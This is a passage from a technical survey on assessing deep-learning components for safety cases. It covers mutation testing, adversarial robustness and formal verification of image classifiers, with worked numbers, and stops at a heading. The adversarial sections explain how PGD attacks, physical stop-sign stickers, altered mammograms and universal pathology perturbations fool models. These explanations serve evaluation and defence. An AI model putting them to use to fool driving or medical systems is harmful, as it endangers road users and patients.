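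MuFF, a tool by Kim and colleagues, keeps producing copies of a mutant until their average accuracy settles. It also weakens connections gradually, whereas older operators make drastic changes. Kim and colleagues report that MuFF generates mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime and that its scores are more sensitive to the quality of the test set, by 25 percentage points on average. Ahmed and colleagues describe MuFF's sensitivity as slightly lower than DeepCrime's, so its gain in speed is more certain than its gain in sensitivity.

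Retraining 20 times does not remove the problem either. Tambon and colleagues trained 200 copies of a digit reader and 200 copies of each of five mutants, each mutant with a different share of the training data removed. They repeatedly drew 20 originals and 20 mutants at random and applied DeepCrime's rule, always with the same test set. They also compared originals with other originals.

| Training data deleted | Share of comparisons that killed the "mutant" |
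|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The rule "kills" an unaltered network 6% of the time, close to the 5% false alarm rate that a significance level of 0.05 allows by design. Those false alarms trouble Tambon and colleagues, but the middle rows show a bigger problem. Two teams with the same code, data and test set could easily reach opposite verdicts on a mutant that has lost a tenth of its training data.

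They solve this by estimating how likely a test set is to kill a mutant. They make 100 random comparisons and count the kills, k. If every probability was equally plausible beforehand, the estimate is a Beta(1 + k, 101 − k) distribution. With 85 kills, its mean is 86 ÷ 102, or 0.84. They repeat this on 100 resampled collections of the trained networks and average the results to account for the limited number of networks.

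They then compare the averaged distribution with two ideal cases, one in which the test set always kills the mutant and one in which it never does. The ratio R is the distance from "never" divided by the distance from "always", so a value above 1 means the result is closer to "always". The new mutation score is the share of mutants whose R exceeds a chosen threshold.

For the five mutants in the table, R was 0.91, 1.00, 1.00, 1.05 and more than 2. Tambon and colleagues suggest 1.15 as a cautious threshold. Only the last mutant reaches it, so the score is 1 out of 5. DeepCrime's rule, applied once to the networks its developers had published, killed three of the five. It killed the mutant with 9.29% of the data missing but not the one with 12.38% missing, which makes little sense. The new method gives both the same R. Its threshold is still partly arbitrary, but a developer can at least report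 how uncertain each verdict is.

### The cost of retraining

Humbatova and colleagues trained 13,400 networks in experiments on five fairly small systems. Tambon and colleagues' method needs about 200 networks per mutant, while DeepCrime needs 20. Training that many may be manageable for a digit reader, but it would take a great deal of computing time for a pedestrian detector that takes days to train. According to a measurement cited by Ahmed and colleagues, altering trained networks is about 150 times faster than retraining.

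Other papers try to reduce the computation that mutation testing takes. *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (2025) speeds up a single run, but it takes the trained model and its mutants as given and doesn't examine how reliable the score is. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes replacing the mutation score with a measure that takes less computation, and reports a positive correlation between the two in a study of 15 kinds of fault. Such a substitute can be no more informative about real faults than the mutation score itself.

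### Do the mutants resemble real faults?

Ahmed and colleagues believe they were the first to directly compare how realistic the two kinds of mutant are. They took real faults and their corrected versions from four public collections, then made mutants of the corrected versions. They trained each version several times and recorded how often each test input exposed the fault or the mutant.

They used two measures. Coupling strength is the extent to which inputs that kill the mutant also expose the real fault, and similarity is the overlap between the two sets of inputs. As a simplified example, suppose four images kill a mutant, six expose the real fault, and two do both. The coupling strength is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and the similarity is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, because there are eight different images.

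Mutants made before training did significantly better on both measures. This supports the method that takes more computation, but these mutants could still miss much of what goes wrong in practice, even if they are more realistic than the others. The collections of real faults are also selective. Ahmed and colleagues cite one study that could reproduce only 3.48% of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) adds that real faults may combine several mistakes, while DeepCrime inserts one at a time.

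### Panichella and Liem's objection

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, question whether these methods are mutation testing at all. They compare training to writing the tests first and then revising the code until enough of them pass. They treat the training algorithm as the programmer, the trained network as the program, and the training data as the tests. Changing a training label therefore changes a test, whereas mutation testing should change only the program.

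On this view, only operators that alter a trained network clearly qualify. But Panichella and Liem point out that some of these are unrealistic, since a training algorithm will never duplicate a layer. They also doubt that the two classical assumptions carry over. Nobody can say how close a network is to "the correct version", because none exists and even a perfect test result may not reflect what people want. It is also unclear what counts as a small fault, because retraining with no change can produce a very different network.

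Tambon and colleagues reply that training data determine what a network learns and so act as part of its specification. Changing the data produces a different model, much as changing the code would. This seems right when the aim is to grade a separate test set, which stays the same throughout. A developer can reasonably ask whether that test set would have revealed a batch of wrong training labels, whatever the exercise is called.

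The doubt about realistic faults is harder to answer. Panichella and Liem give the example of biased data collection, which may do great harm even if no single data point is wrong. DeepCrime's operators imitate mistakes in building a network, but a detector built without them can still miss a man carrying a mattress.

### Using the score in a safety case

A mutation score measures the quality of the test set, not the model. A detector that misses a third of all pedestrians could have a test set with a perfect score, if the test set reveals when a mutant does worse. Ma and colleagues even discard every image that the original network gets wrong before they calculate the score. The score can support a claim that the tests would detect certain development faults, but the developer needs the test results themselves to support any claim about the model.

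"Mutation" also has another meaning that can confuse an assessor. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, puts fuzzing and metamorphic testing under the heading "Mutation testing". Both usually alter the inputs rather than the model. Fuzzing generates many altered inputs to find a failure, and metamorphic testing checks that an expected relationship holds, for example that a slightly darker road image produces the same steering angle. Both are used to find errors in the model, so a count of their "mutants" is not a mutation score.

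Developers can use surviving mutants to improve a test set, and *DeepMetis* (2021) automates this by generating inputs that raise the score. For a safety case, choosing mutants that match a hazard may be more useful. Ma and colleagues include operators that remove only one kind of training data. For example, a developer could remove every example of a wheelchair user from the training data, retrain the detector and check whether the test set reveals the damage.

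The invented pedestrian test set from the discussion of situation coverage has 7,125 images, of which 69 show wheelchair users. Suppose the original detector finds 90% of the wheelchair users and the mutant finds 70%, with no other difference. The overall detection rate falls by only 0.19 percentage points. If the rate varies between retrained detectors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the effect size is about 0.4 and the mutant survives. On the 69 images alone, the original finds about 62 people and the mutant about 48, a difference that is much easier to detect. The developer should therefore apply the rule to each important group separately.

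## What do adversarial attacks reveal?

An adversarial attack tests a model by searching for a slight change to an input that produces a wrong answer. Coverage and mutation scores instead grade a set of tests.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write this search as an optimisation problem:

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and δ is the change to the image. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for δ*, the change within the size limit γ that raises the loss the most. The most common limit applies to each pixel value separately. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, which is often too little for a person to notice.

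The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker's program calculates the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, which pushes the model towards a mistake. If a pixel moves further from its original value than a set limit, the program returns it to the nearest allowed value, which is the "projection". The program then recalculates the gradient for the altered image and repeats these steps, often 10 to 100 times. For example, with a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 reaches 128 after four upward steps and stays there unless the gradient changes direction.

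PGD needs access to the model's weights. An attacker without this access can prepare the change on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack tries only some of those perturbations, so it can give an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 40 of those 90. Its robust accuracy is at most 50%. If a second attack fools it on another 15, the upper bound falls to 35%. The true figure could be lower still, because both attacks may have missed perturbations that fool the model.

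Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to keep its loss low on the worst of a sample of random perturbations. Its accuracy was 41.79% under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with 10 steps, 33.45% with 20 steps, and 0% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. A developer who ran only the first attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 42% when the true figure was 0%.

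Many early defences failed in a similar way. Some hid or distorted the gradient, for example by adding randomness, so PGD had no useful direction to follow even though adversarial examples still existed. When researchers estimated the gradient in other ways, the apparent robustness disappeared.

Testers now take two precautions. First, they use a standard suite such as AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". Second, they design an adaptive attack, tailored to the particular defence, because no fixed suite can cover every defence. The testing tool in *Auto-ART* (2026) adds a check for misleading gradients by comparing attacks that have access to the model's internals with attacks that do not. Attacks with access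 have more information, so if they do clearly worse, the gradients may be misleading.

Adversarial training has held up best as a defence. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained this way scored 50.86% under 10-step PGD and still scored 46.34% under AutoAttack.

### Current results and their cost

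*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model for each of three collections of photographs, along with the best ordinary accuracy any model has reached.

| Collection | Limit | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
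| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, and CIFAR-10 is a much easier task than finding pedestrians in traffic. The newest model listed dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

Making a model robust to attacks also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models scored on average 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models with the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network made about 5 errors per 100 unaltered images, while the adversarially trained one made 16. In a clinic, extra errors like these would affect patients every day, even if no one attacked the system.

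Robust accuracy, like neuron coverage, depends on a chosen threshold. For robust accuracy, this is the size limit on the attack's changes to the input, and for neuron coverage it is the activation level. Neither figure means much without its threshold. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one training method gave a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a limit of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The developer therefore has to justify the limit as well as the score.

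### Four kinds of robustness test

"Robustness" can refer to four quite different tests.

| Test | What changes | What the tester learns | Main relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case pixel changes | The digital image, by a small and carefully chosen amount | Whether the search can find any allowed change that causes an error | Malicious interference |
| Physical changes | An object in the scene, such as a sign with stickers on it | Whether the change still works through a real camera | Malicious interference |
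| Natural corruptions | Image quality, through fog, blur or scanner noise | How far performance falls as conditions worsen | Accidents |
| Random nearby inputs | The digital image, by a small random amount | What proportion of changes cause an error | Accidents, if the noise is realistic |

The distinction between accidents and attacks matters because a safety case usually depends on how often hazards occur. Engineers can't estimate the frequency of attacks the way they estimate how often a car will meet fog, because an attacker chooses the time and place. The attacker may also put a pattern that would never arise by chance on the sign where it does the most harm.

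In the car industry, ISO 21448 covers the limitations of working systems and excludes attacks, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity. In practice, the two can be grouped together. Shahbeigi and colleagues, for example, list "malicious attacks" as one of their camera factors, alongside an unstable power supply. The developer will need different evidence for attacks than for the other factors.

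Testing a model on natural corruptions is fairly simple. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs, including fog, blur and sensor noise, at five levels of severity each. Reporting accuracy for each kind and level shows where the model starts to fail, although artificial fog may differ from real fog.

In medicine, the tester can also compare the model with clinicians. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* describes a study in which ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams. The researchers removed fine detail from every exam, to a different degree for each radiologist. If the radiologists do as badly as the model at the same level of blur, the image may contain too little information, but if they do much better, the model has a weakness of its own. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts had cancer, and one type of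 lesion appeared in just four of those, so the study provides little evidence about rarer signs.

### How many nearby inputs fail?

The fourth test gives the probability that a model still answers correctly after a random change of limited size. Researchers call this probabilistic robustness:

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here f(x + δ) is the model's output for the changed image. The result depends on how the tester draws δ, which could be uniform noise or noise closer to that of a real sensor.

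Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how far this measure can differ from robust accuracy. The table reports results for Carlini and Wagner's attack and for uniform noise. A noise limit of 0.03 is roughly 8/255. The two noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

| Training | No change | Under attack | Random noise up to 0.03 | Random noise up to 0.12 |
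|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 49.18% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The attack fooled the ordinary network on every image, but almost 98% of random changes of a similar size did not fool it. Changes that fool the network exist for every image but are usually rare.

The noise columns, where adversarial training scores higher than ordinary training at both levels, leave out the images that each network gets wrong without noise. Multiplying by accuracy without noise corrects for this. With weak noise, the ordinary network is right 0.9485 × 0.9764 = 92.6% of the time and the adversarially trained one 83.5%. With strong noise, the figures are 44.6% and 79.5%. A developer who worries only about slight sensor noise would therefore do better with the ordinary network.

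An average can also hide a few very fragile images. For about 10% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly, more than 1% of the weak random changes caused an error. The developer needs to know whether those images have something in common, such as small or partly hidden objects.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons to base a safety argument on the proportion of failures rather than a yes-or-no test for adversarial examples. The test provides no further information about the model's robustness once someone has found an adversarial example. Every practical application also accepts some risk, so the proportion has to be low enough but need not be zero.

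Estimating a very small proportion takes a lot of computation. If one change in a million causes an error, a tester who draws changes at random needs about a million to find one failure. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists more efficient methods designed for rare events. But even a precise estimate applies only to the kind of noise the tester chose. Fog and a dirty lens affect whole regions of an image at once, so a low failure rate under independent pixel noise may not hold for them. To estimate overall risk, the developer must also account for how often each kind of image occurs in use.

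### Stickers on stop signs

In the best-known driving study, an older paper titled *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They searched for a pattern that would work from many distances and angles, and made it look like graffiti. Their classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

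Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier they attacked and had full access to it. It also received images already cropped to the sign, while a real car first has to find the sign in the scene. They mention an experiment from the same period in which altered signs did not fool object detectors, although they later extended their own attack to one detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

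Attacks succeeded much less often in a broader test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tried them on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They could not see the cars' software, so they prepared the signs using two public models as substitutes. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both involving the same car's recognition of stop signs, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks on unfamiliar models.

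Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may explain part of the gap. After a sign had been in view for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory until they passed its location, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack blocks each with a probability of 0.9, for example, the sign stays hidden only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Memory helps an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign, because one success is enough. With ten independent chances and a success probability of 0.1 for each, that attack works 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time.

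Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. The team also drove at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park, so the results may not hold at normal speed or in the rain.

Other parts of the vehicle can also limit the harm from an attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection could still fail to affect a complete driving system. In a road test in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a stop sign printed with an adversarial pattern fooled a vehicle's object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model in the vehicle still found the sign. The pattern targeted only the first model, so a developer should try an adaptive attack against both before relying on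 the second as a safeguard.

### Altered mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) studied a model that detects breast cancer, using 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained image generators to insert signs of cancer into negative images and remove them from positive ones. They altered every test image this way, but measured the attack's success rate only on images the model had classified correctly before the change.

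| Original image | Classified correctly | Altered version fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 44 of 74 | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| No cancer | 319 of 364 | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Total | 363 of 438 | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

Zhou and colleagues asked five breast-imaging radiologists to judge whether images were real, and they identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. The radiologists then trained on 100 pairs of real and altered images. After this training, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real images, so a short course of examples is not a dependable safeguard.

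Unlike the tiny pixel changes described earlier, this attack alters the visible signs of disease. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of cancer from non-cancer, the model scored 0.82 on the original images. It scored 0.94 on the altered ones when their new appearance counted as the correct answer, so it seems to have read them much as they looked. A more robust model would not solve that problem, but better protection of the hospital's image files might. The table also shows that the model missed 30 of 74 cancers even without an attack.

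Later work has looked at much smaller changes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that perturbations of 0.004, about one brightness step out of 255, cut accuracy to 25.6% for CT scans, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI. *LatAtk* cites a finding that medical images need smaller changes than ordinary photographs, but that the altered images are easier to detect. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes an attack that uses one fixed noise pattern for every tissue image, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new change for each patient.

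### Do worst-case changes matter for safety?

Zhao argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary where nobody is trying to cause harm. He links worst-case robustness to security and the proportion of failing inputs to safety. The CIFAR-10 results partly support him, since the network that failed under attack on every image handled almost all weak random noise. Adversarial training could make a system less safe in ordinary use if it adds more errors there than it prevents.

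Adversarial attacks may reveal that a model relies on fragile features. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* infers from the small size of the perturbations that the models rely on fine patterns that clinicians cannot see. If so, a new scanner or a change in image compression might disrupt the same patterns by accident. This kind of accidental failure is plausible, but a successful attack doesn't prove that it will happen. Training with random noise made the CIFAR-10 network much more resistant to noise but left it almost defenceless against attack. A model can therefore have one weakness without the other, so the developer has to test the new scanner directly.

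The other reply is that security failures also injure people. A patient whose cancer goes untreated is harmed whether the cause was a blurred image or a hacker. Attackers often have simpler options, such as removing a stop sign, but stickers that look like graffiti may fool a car without alerting anyone nearby. The overall safety case must therefore still cover attacks, even though ISO 21448 excludes them. The developer must deal with them in a security analysis, which should consider who could gain access, what they could change and which other safeguards would remain.

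To assess the risk of accidental failures, developers should spend most of their testing effort on natural corruptions and realistic random noise. Attacks are still useful for finding possible weaknesses to investigate. For example, if small changes to images repeatedly make a detector miss distant pedestrians, the developer should collect more images of distant pedestrians in fog and low light and measure how often the detector misses them.

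## What can formal verification prove?

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. It can therefore rule out harmful changes within that set, including any that an attack failed to find.

For an image classifier, the property is usually local robustness: for every input within distance e of a given image, the predicted class stays the same. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write it in this form:

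for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ e, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here x is the given image, x′ is an altered version, f(x) is the list of scores the network gives the classes, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel value, as in most attacks.

A verifier is a program that checks this property for a whole set of altered images at once, because there are too many to test one by one. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If each pixel can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10³⁷⁴. The verifier either returns a proof, returns a counterexample (an altered image that breaks the property), or reaches its time limit without an answer.

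### Exact solvers

Most networks that people verify use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so it is either on or off. Once a solver fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can find its lowest value. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, which can be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, for a network with 300 neurons.

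Reluplex, a solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most of these patterns. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting a candidate solution break the ReLU rule for some neurons and then repairing the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the repairs keep failing. Given enough time, it reaches a definite answer.

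The test problem for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

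### Bound propagation

A faster approach calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the lower end of the final output's range is above zero, the proof is complete.

Consider a tiny network with inputs x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, each allowed to move by 0.1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

output = 2h1 + h2 − 0.4

A positive output means the classification is correct. For the original inputs, h1 is 0.2, h2 is 0.5 and the output is 0.5. The verifier has to show that the output stays positive for every x1 from 0.5 to 0.7 and every x2 from 0.3 to 0.5.

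Interval bounds track only the lowest and highest value of each neuron.

1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h1 is at least 0.
2. The sum x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so h2 is at least 0.3.
3. The output is therefore at least 2 × 0 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove anything, because it combines the lowest h1 and the lowest h2, which occur at different values of x2 (0.5 and 0.3).

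Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Neither expression inside a ReLU can go below zero here, so both neurons simply pass on their inputs:

output = 2(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.4 = 3x1 − x2 − 0.9

The true minimum occurs at the smallest x1 and the largest x2, where the value is 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1. This is positive, so the property holds.

Larger changes make the problem harder. If each input can move by 0.14, x1 − x2 ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, and h1 may be on or off. The verifier then replaces h1 with a straight line that never lies above it, a(x1 − x2), where the slope a can be anything from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1, the lower bound on the output is −0.06 and the proof fails. With a slope of 0.5, x2 cancels out, leaving 2x1 − 0.9, which is at least 0.02, and the proof succeeds. Because the result depends on the slopes, the verifier α,β-CROWN searches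 for those that give the best bound.

### Branch-and-bound

In a large network, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum. Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting an uncertain neuron into two cases and bounding each separately. In the example with changes of up to 0.14, the cases are as follows.

- If x1 ≥ x2, h1 is on and the output is 3x1 − x2 − 0.9. Since x2 is at most x1, this is at least 2x1 − 0.9, and so at least 0.02.
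- If x1 < x2, h1 is off and the output is x1 + x2 − 0.9. Since x2 is greater than x1, this is more than 2x1 − 0.9, and so more than 0.02.

The bounds for both cases are positive, which completes the proof. The verifier has to use the condition that defines each case, because without these conditions the bounds would be −0.06 and −0.18 and the split would not help. α,β-CROWN includes these conditions in its bound calculation.

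Every split adds cases, so the running time is still exponential in the worst case, but the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bound is positive. Much recent research is on dropping cases sooner. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the α,β-CROWN team describes a new step that can cut the problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of some neural controllers.

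### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives every entrant the same networks and properties, on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won each year from 2021 to 2025 and again in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Network | Size | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
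|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a classifier for ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
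| Reduced YOLO object detector | 52 × 52-pixel input | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the questions about it allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, yet more than a third of the questions about them remained unresolved. The share of questions that ended in a proof does not estimate robust accuracy, because several benchmarks exclude the easiest images.

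*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) includes the objection that formal verification could handle only small networks or changes to a few input values. The VGG16 results weaken this objection because the questions involved changes ranging from single pixels to all 150,528 input values. However, the results cover only 18 questions about one network, which is still far from routine use.

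The traffic-sign networks classified between 82% and 96% of ordinary German signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could not prove any of the 45 robustness properties tested. At least 36 of these properties were false, so a better verifier could not have proved them either. The tests covered only three images per network, with five sizes of change to each image.

The YOLO result is more encouraging, but the property is weak because it requires only that at least one box keep identifying the same object with sufficient confidence. It does not limit false detections or errors in the object's position, both of which matter when a car has to brake for a stop sign. The detector is also a much smaller version of YOLOv2.

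Medical imaging is further behind. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses medical images, and the closest is a small text classifier trained on medical queries. Clinical models are also often deeper than the benchmark networks. The chest X-ray classifier CheXNet, which *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses as its typical example, has 121 layers, whereas the deeper of the competition's two CIFAR-100 networks has 21.

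### Combining attacks with proofs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. If 52% of images are still classified correctly under the best attack and a verifier proves robustness for 45%, robust accuracy lies between 45% and 52%. For the 7% in between, the attack found no error and the verifier found no proof. A stronger attack may lower the upper bound, and more computing time for the verifier may raise the lower one. A safety case that claims a guarantee can use only the 45% figure.

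The competition includes networks that Kaulen trained to be easy to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The upper bound in the last column below counts the undecided images as proved.

| CIFAR-10 network | Limit | Accuracy with no change | Proved | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
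| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but its range lies entirely within the wide network's. The wide network could therefore be more robust but harder to verify. A developer who compares models by certified accuracy alone may choose the one that is easier to verify, even if it is less robust.

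A developer may also have to give up accuracy to get a proof. At the limit in the third row, the network classifies 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.60% for the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. The two networks differ in architecture and training, so the need for proofs may not explain the whole gap.

The competition also shows that a weak attack can miss many counterexamples. One set of 60 synthetic problems contains counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

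### Retraining can change certified accuracy

A proof applies to one set of weights. Le and Cao trained ten networks to read digits, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They tried to verify each network on the same 100 images. Ordinary accuracy was almost identical across the networks, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At a limit of 0.007, mean certified accuracy was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

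Some of this variation may reflect how easy each network was to verify, because Le and Cao limited verification to five minutes per image. They also used only ten seeds and one small architecture. But the variation is so large that a developer who retrains a model, even on the same data, should discard the old figure and run the verifier again.

One response is to train many networks and keep the one with the most proofs on a set of images. Le and Cao object that this network may have the most proofs on those images only by chance. They split their 100 images in half and checked whether the networks with more proofs on one half also had more on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for images of digits, but fell as low as 0.311 for images of frost on Mars. The proofs for the chosen network are still valid, but the developer should estimate its certified accuracy on new images.

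### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for an exact proof. It wraps the network in a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the most common answer if that answer leads by enough.

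For noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the answer can't change within this distance:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), provided p > 0.5

Here p is the probability that the network gives the leading answer on a noisy copy. A normal variable has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

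The formula is exact, but nobody knows p exactly for a large network, so the developer has to estimate it from samples and the guarantee is statistical. Suppose the network's most common answer on a small first sample is "tumour", and it then gives this answer on all of 1,000 new noisy copies. If p were 0.9931, the chance of this would be about 0.1%, because 0.9931¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001. The developer can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.25, the certified distance is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62.

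Each such certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about ten in 10,000 could be wrong. Using more samples increases the distance slowly. If all of 100,000 copies agreed, it would rise only to about 0.95.

A distance of 0.62 allows a large change to a single pixel but very little change to a whole image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 input values of VGG16, it changes each value by about 0.4 of a step on a 255-step brightness scale. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network. A car that processes 30 frames a second with 1,000 noisy copies of each would have to run the network 30,000 times a second.

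Speed matters less in a clinic, and smoothing has made more progress there than exact proofs. *CalCErt* (2026) describes research on certified robustness in medical imaging as recent and mentions two smoothing-based methods, one for outlining structures in medical images and one for handling noise and changes in the data. *CalCErt* itself tries to certify calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This could matter if a clinic uses the model's confidence to decide which patients to refer, because a small change to the input might make the confidence misleading without changing the diagnosis.

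### What a proof leaves open

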